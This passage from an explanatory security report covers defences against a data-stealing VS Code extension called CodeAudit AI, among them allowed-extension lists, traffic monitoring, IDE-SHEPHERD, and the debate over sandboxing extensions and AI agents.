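Uninstalling the extension stops further collection, but it doesn't delete text that has already reached the server, or any copies made by the server's operator or someone on the network path. Sam could ask the operator to delete her data, but she couldn't check whether it had. Cancelling and replacing her passwords and other secrets protects her even if nobody deletes anything, because the old ones no longer work.

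### Which defences would have worked

The table applies the main preventive measures to the behaviour Zargarov describes. Nobody appears to have tested any of them against CodeAudit AI itself.

| Measure | What it would have seen or stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the listing | No account of data collection and a dead repository link, but no sign of the paste upload | A few minutes per extension; many harmless extensions look the same |
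| Publisher-trust dialog | Only the publisher's identity | One click |
| Workspace Trust | Nothing in a project the developer trusted | Restricted Mode limits the terminal, debugging and AI agents |
| List of allowed extensions | Would have blocked it unless someone had approved it | Staff time for reviews; developers wait for new tools |
| Private marketplace | Would have kept it out of the catalogue unless someone had approved it | Reviews, plus the work of running a catalogue |
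| Monitoring outgoing traffic | Could have seen the uploads and read their contents | Equipment and staff; security staff may see private traffic |
| IDE-SHEPHERD | Might have flagged the extension or recorded its connections, but probably wouldn't have blocked it | Free, but adds another extension with full access |

An allowed-extension list would have been the most reliable of these because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising bad behaviour. Version 1.96 of VS Code introduced the setting, called `extensions.allowed`. Microsoft's *Manage extensions in enterprise environments* explains that it can allow or block extensions by publisher, identifier, version or platform. Larkfield might begin with this:

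```json
"extensions.allowed": {
  "microsoft": true,
  "redhat.java": true
}
```

VS Code would then run Microsoft's extensions and Red Hat's Java extension, and block all others. By default, it allows every extension. A company can enforce the list through a central policy, which overrides developers' own settings, according to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*. Tenable's *1.2.1 (L2) Ensure 'AllowedExtensions' is configured*, an item in a security checklist, recommends such a list partly to prevent "unintended information disclosure to third parties", which fits this case.

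If CodeAudit AI was already on a machine when Larkfield introduced the list, VS Code would disable it but not uninstall it. The uploads would stop, but the local log could stay on the disk.

The list's value depends on how well each extension is reviewed. CodeAudit AI did what it advertised, so a reviewer who tried the review command and ran a virus scan might well have approved it. Zargarov recommends examining what an extension does while it runs. A useful test of CodeAudit AI would have been to install it on a spare machine, record the network traffic and paste in a few hundred characters of dummy code without asking the extension to do anything. The test should also have included switching Git branches and leaving the editor open for a while, since either could trigger metadata uploads. An hour of this would probably have exposed the extension, but a company would have to repeat the test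 for each update or approve only particular versions, which delays security fixes.

A private marketplace goes further by giving developers the company's own catalogue. *Introducing the Visual Studio Code Private Marketplace* (Iyer, 2025) describes Microsoft's version as a way to choose which public extensions staff see and to host internal ones privately. If the company also hosts its own copies of public extensions, it can make sure developers install the same package it reviewed. A private marketplace would have done little more than a well-kept allowed list to keep out CodeAudit AI, and a small company may not have anyone to run a marketplace.

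A developer working alone has fewer options. Microsoft suggests checking an extension's ratings, its licence and the publisher's answers to questions. Good ratings would mostly show that people liked CodeAudit AI's reviews. Asking the publisher what data the extension sends, and when, might be more useful, although the answer could be wrong. Turning off telemetry in VS Code doesn't guarantee that an extension will stop sending data, because it can ignore that setting. The more intrusive Open VSX counterfeits read the setting and sent its status to their server with the other data, according to The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026).

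Workspace Trust would not have protected Sam, because she was working on her own employer's project and had good reason to trust it. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* cautions that even Restricted Mode can't prevent a malicious extension from running code and ignoring the restrictions. Datadog adds that Cursor turns Restricted Mode off by default because it interferes with the AI features.

### Watching the traffic

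CodeAudit AI would have been unusually easy to catch because it didn't encrypt its uploads. A company could have read them without installing a certificate on every developer's machine, as it would have to for HTTPS. A filter that looks for passwords and keys could have spotted Sam's database password, though probably not her fraud threshold.

Blocking the traffic in advance is harder. Before October 2026 the server's address presumably wasn't on any blocklist, and developers contact too many websites for most companies to approve each one. A rule against plain HTTP to bare IP addresses might have worked, but it would have broken some test servers and older equipment. It also wouldn't have stopped the local log from growing.

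Blocking an address may not work for long if the operator has prepared a fallback address, as the Open VSX counterfeiters had, but Zargarov doesn't report one in CodeAudit AI. She recommends Akamai API Security but doesn't report testing it on this extension.

IDE-SHEPHERD, the free extension that Datadog released in January 2026, monitors other extensions from inside the editor. It loads early in the extension host and replaces parts of Node.js with its own versions, which lets it inspect other extensions' program launches and web requests before they happen. In one demonstration, it stopped a malicious extension from running a hidden PowerShell command that would have downloaded a script from the internet.

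IDE-SHEPHERD is less well suited to catching CodeAudit AI. It compares the destination of each web request with domains that attackers are known to use, and CodeAudit AI's server wasn't a known threat. Datadog says the tool logs everything it intercepts, so a developer who read the log might have noticed the connections. But the tool would have missed them if CodeAudit AI used a networking method it doesn't cover. Datadog names Node.js's `http` and `https` modules, and there are other ways to send a request.

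IDE-SHEPHERD also gives each extension a risk score, based on signs such as missing documentation, a missing repository link or a `*` trigger that starts the extension with the editor. CodeAudit AI's sparse documentation might have raised its score. Its repository link led nowhere, but the extension could still have passed a check for missing links. Many small, legitimate extensions would get similar scores.

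Because IDE-SHEPHERD is open source, anyone could now add a rule for CodeAudit AI's server. A rule that warned about any upload soon after a long paste might catch similar extensions, but it would also flag normal uploads by autocomplete assistants. Since IDE-SHEPHERD runs in the same process as the extensions it monitors, a malicious extension could in principle try to undo IDE-SHEPHERD's changes.

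None of this replaces defences against tampered updates. The backdoored Claude Code extension imitated a product that many companies would have approved. It was available on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October, far longer than VS Code's two-hour update delay. Uninstalling it wasn't enough because, as Help Net Security reported, its connection to the attackers kept running after the editor closed. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) gives clean-up guidance for that attack.

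### The argument over permissions and sandboxes

These measures are meant to screen extensions or detect ones that misbehave, but none reduces what an approved extension can do.

Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, proposes that the more access outside software gets, the more tightly an organisation should control which version it admits, how the software arrives and how quickly it can be withdrawn. An extension that can read source code may score 2 for access on a scale from 0 to 3. Brandes argues that installing such an extension straight from a public catalogue, with automatic updates and no central inventory, can fall short of the control that this level of access requires.

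The scores are Brandes's own judgement, but the rule is useful because it also allows for closing the gap by giving the software less access. VS Code has no general way to limit an extension's access. Larkfield can approve or block CodeAudit AI as a whole, but it can't allow the review command and block the paste upload.

The case for permissions rests on least privilege, the old security principle that a program should get only the access it needs. A spelling checker has to read every edit but often doesn't need the internet. If VS Code could block the checker's internet access, the text couldn't leave the machine, and it wouldn't matter much whether the checker's author was honest.

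An AI reviewer needs both code and a network connection, so a useful permission system would have to be more precise. VS Code could require each extension to declare which servers it contacts and to use HTTPS. CodeAudit AI's listing would then have shown a bare IP address, and its unencrypted uploads would have failed. But the publisher could have switched to a domain name and HTTPS and kept collecting pasted code.

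A stricter design would let an extension send code only after the user had asked for something. That would have stopped the paste upload, but it would also stop autocomplete, so autocomplete tools would need a separate permission to send code in the background. If an extension that only reviews code on demand asked for that permission, the request would at least look odd.

The main objection is compatibility, because many existing extensions start other programs, such as compilers, test runners and Git. If VS Code blocked an extension's own web requests but still let it start any program, the extension could send the data through a tool like `curl`. The sandbox would therefore have to cover those programs too, and many of them legitimately need the network or files outside the project.

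In early 2026, a VS Code team member who goes by Tyriar said that the editor and its extensions "can execute code based on files within the folder" to provide features such as autocomplete and testing (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). He was defending Workspace Trust after attacks that used malicious project folders, so it would be unfair to read this as Microsoft's position on extension sandboxing. He also argued that turning off automatic tasks by default wouldn't protect someone who trusted a malicious folder. Permission prompts have the same weakness, since people who want a tool to work will often click "Allow".

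Compatibility is a good reason not to sandbox every extension at once, but a weaker reason not to offer an optional sandbox. New extensions could adopt it while old ones ran unchanged, and companies could require it for the tools that handle their most sensitive code. Extensions for the browser version of VS Code already run without Node.js, so some of the necessary adaptation has been done.

Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that exploring "signed and sandboxed extensions" was one of the main themes for VS Code's development that year. Microsoft has since added signing, but by early December 2026 it didn't appear to have announced a general sandbox or permission system for extensions.

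Microsoft has moved much faster on AI agents. Version 1.112 added a sandbox on macOS and Linux for MCP servers, the helper programs that connect AI models to tools and data. NT Compatible reports that the sandbox restricts which files these servers can reach. In October 2026, version 1.142 let administrators enforce sandboxing and permission rules for agents, according to *Microsoft publie Visual Studio Code 1.142*. Version 1.148, released on 25 November, added experimental profiles that can, for example, allow agents network access on one machine and limit it on another, according to IT之家's *微软发布 Visual Studio Code 1.148*.

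Agents are probably an easier place to start, because they are new and have far fewer old add-ons that depend on unrestricted access.

For now, developers can confine an extension by opening the project in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Most extensions that work on code then run inside it, where they can't normally read SSH keys or other projects on the laptop unless the developer has shared them. CodeAudit AI would still have seen every edit to the project and uploaded the long pastes. Cutting off the container's network access would have stopped the uploads, but also the AI reviews.
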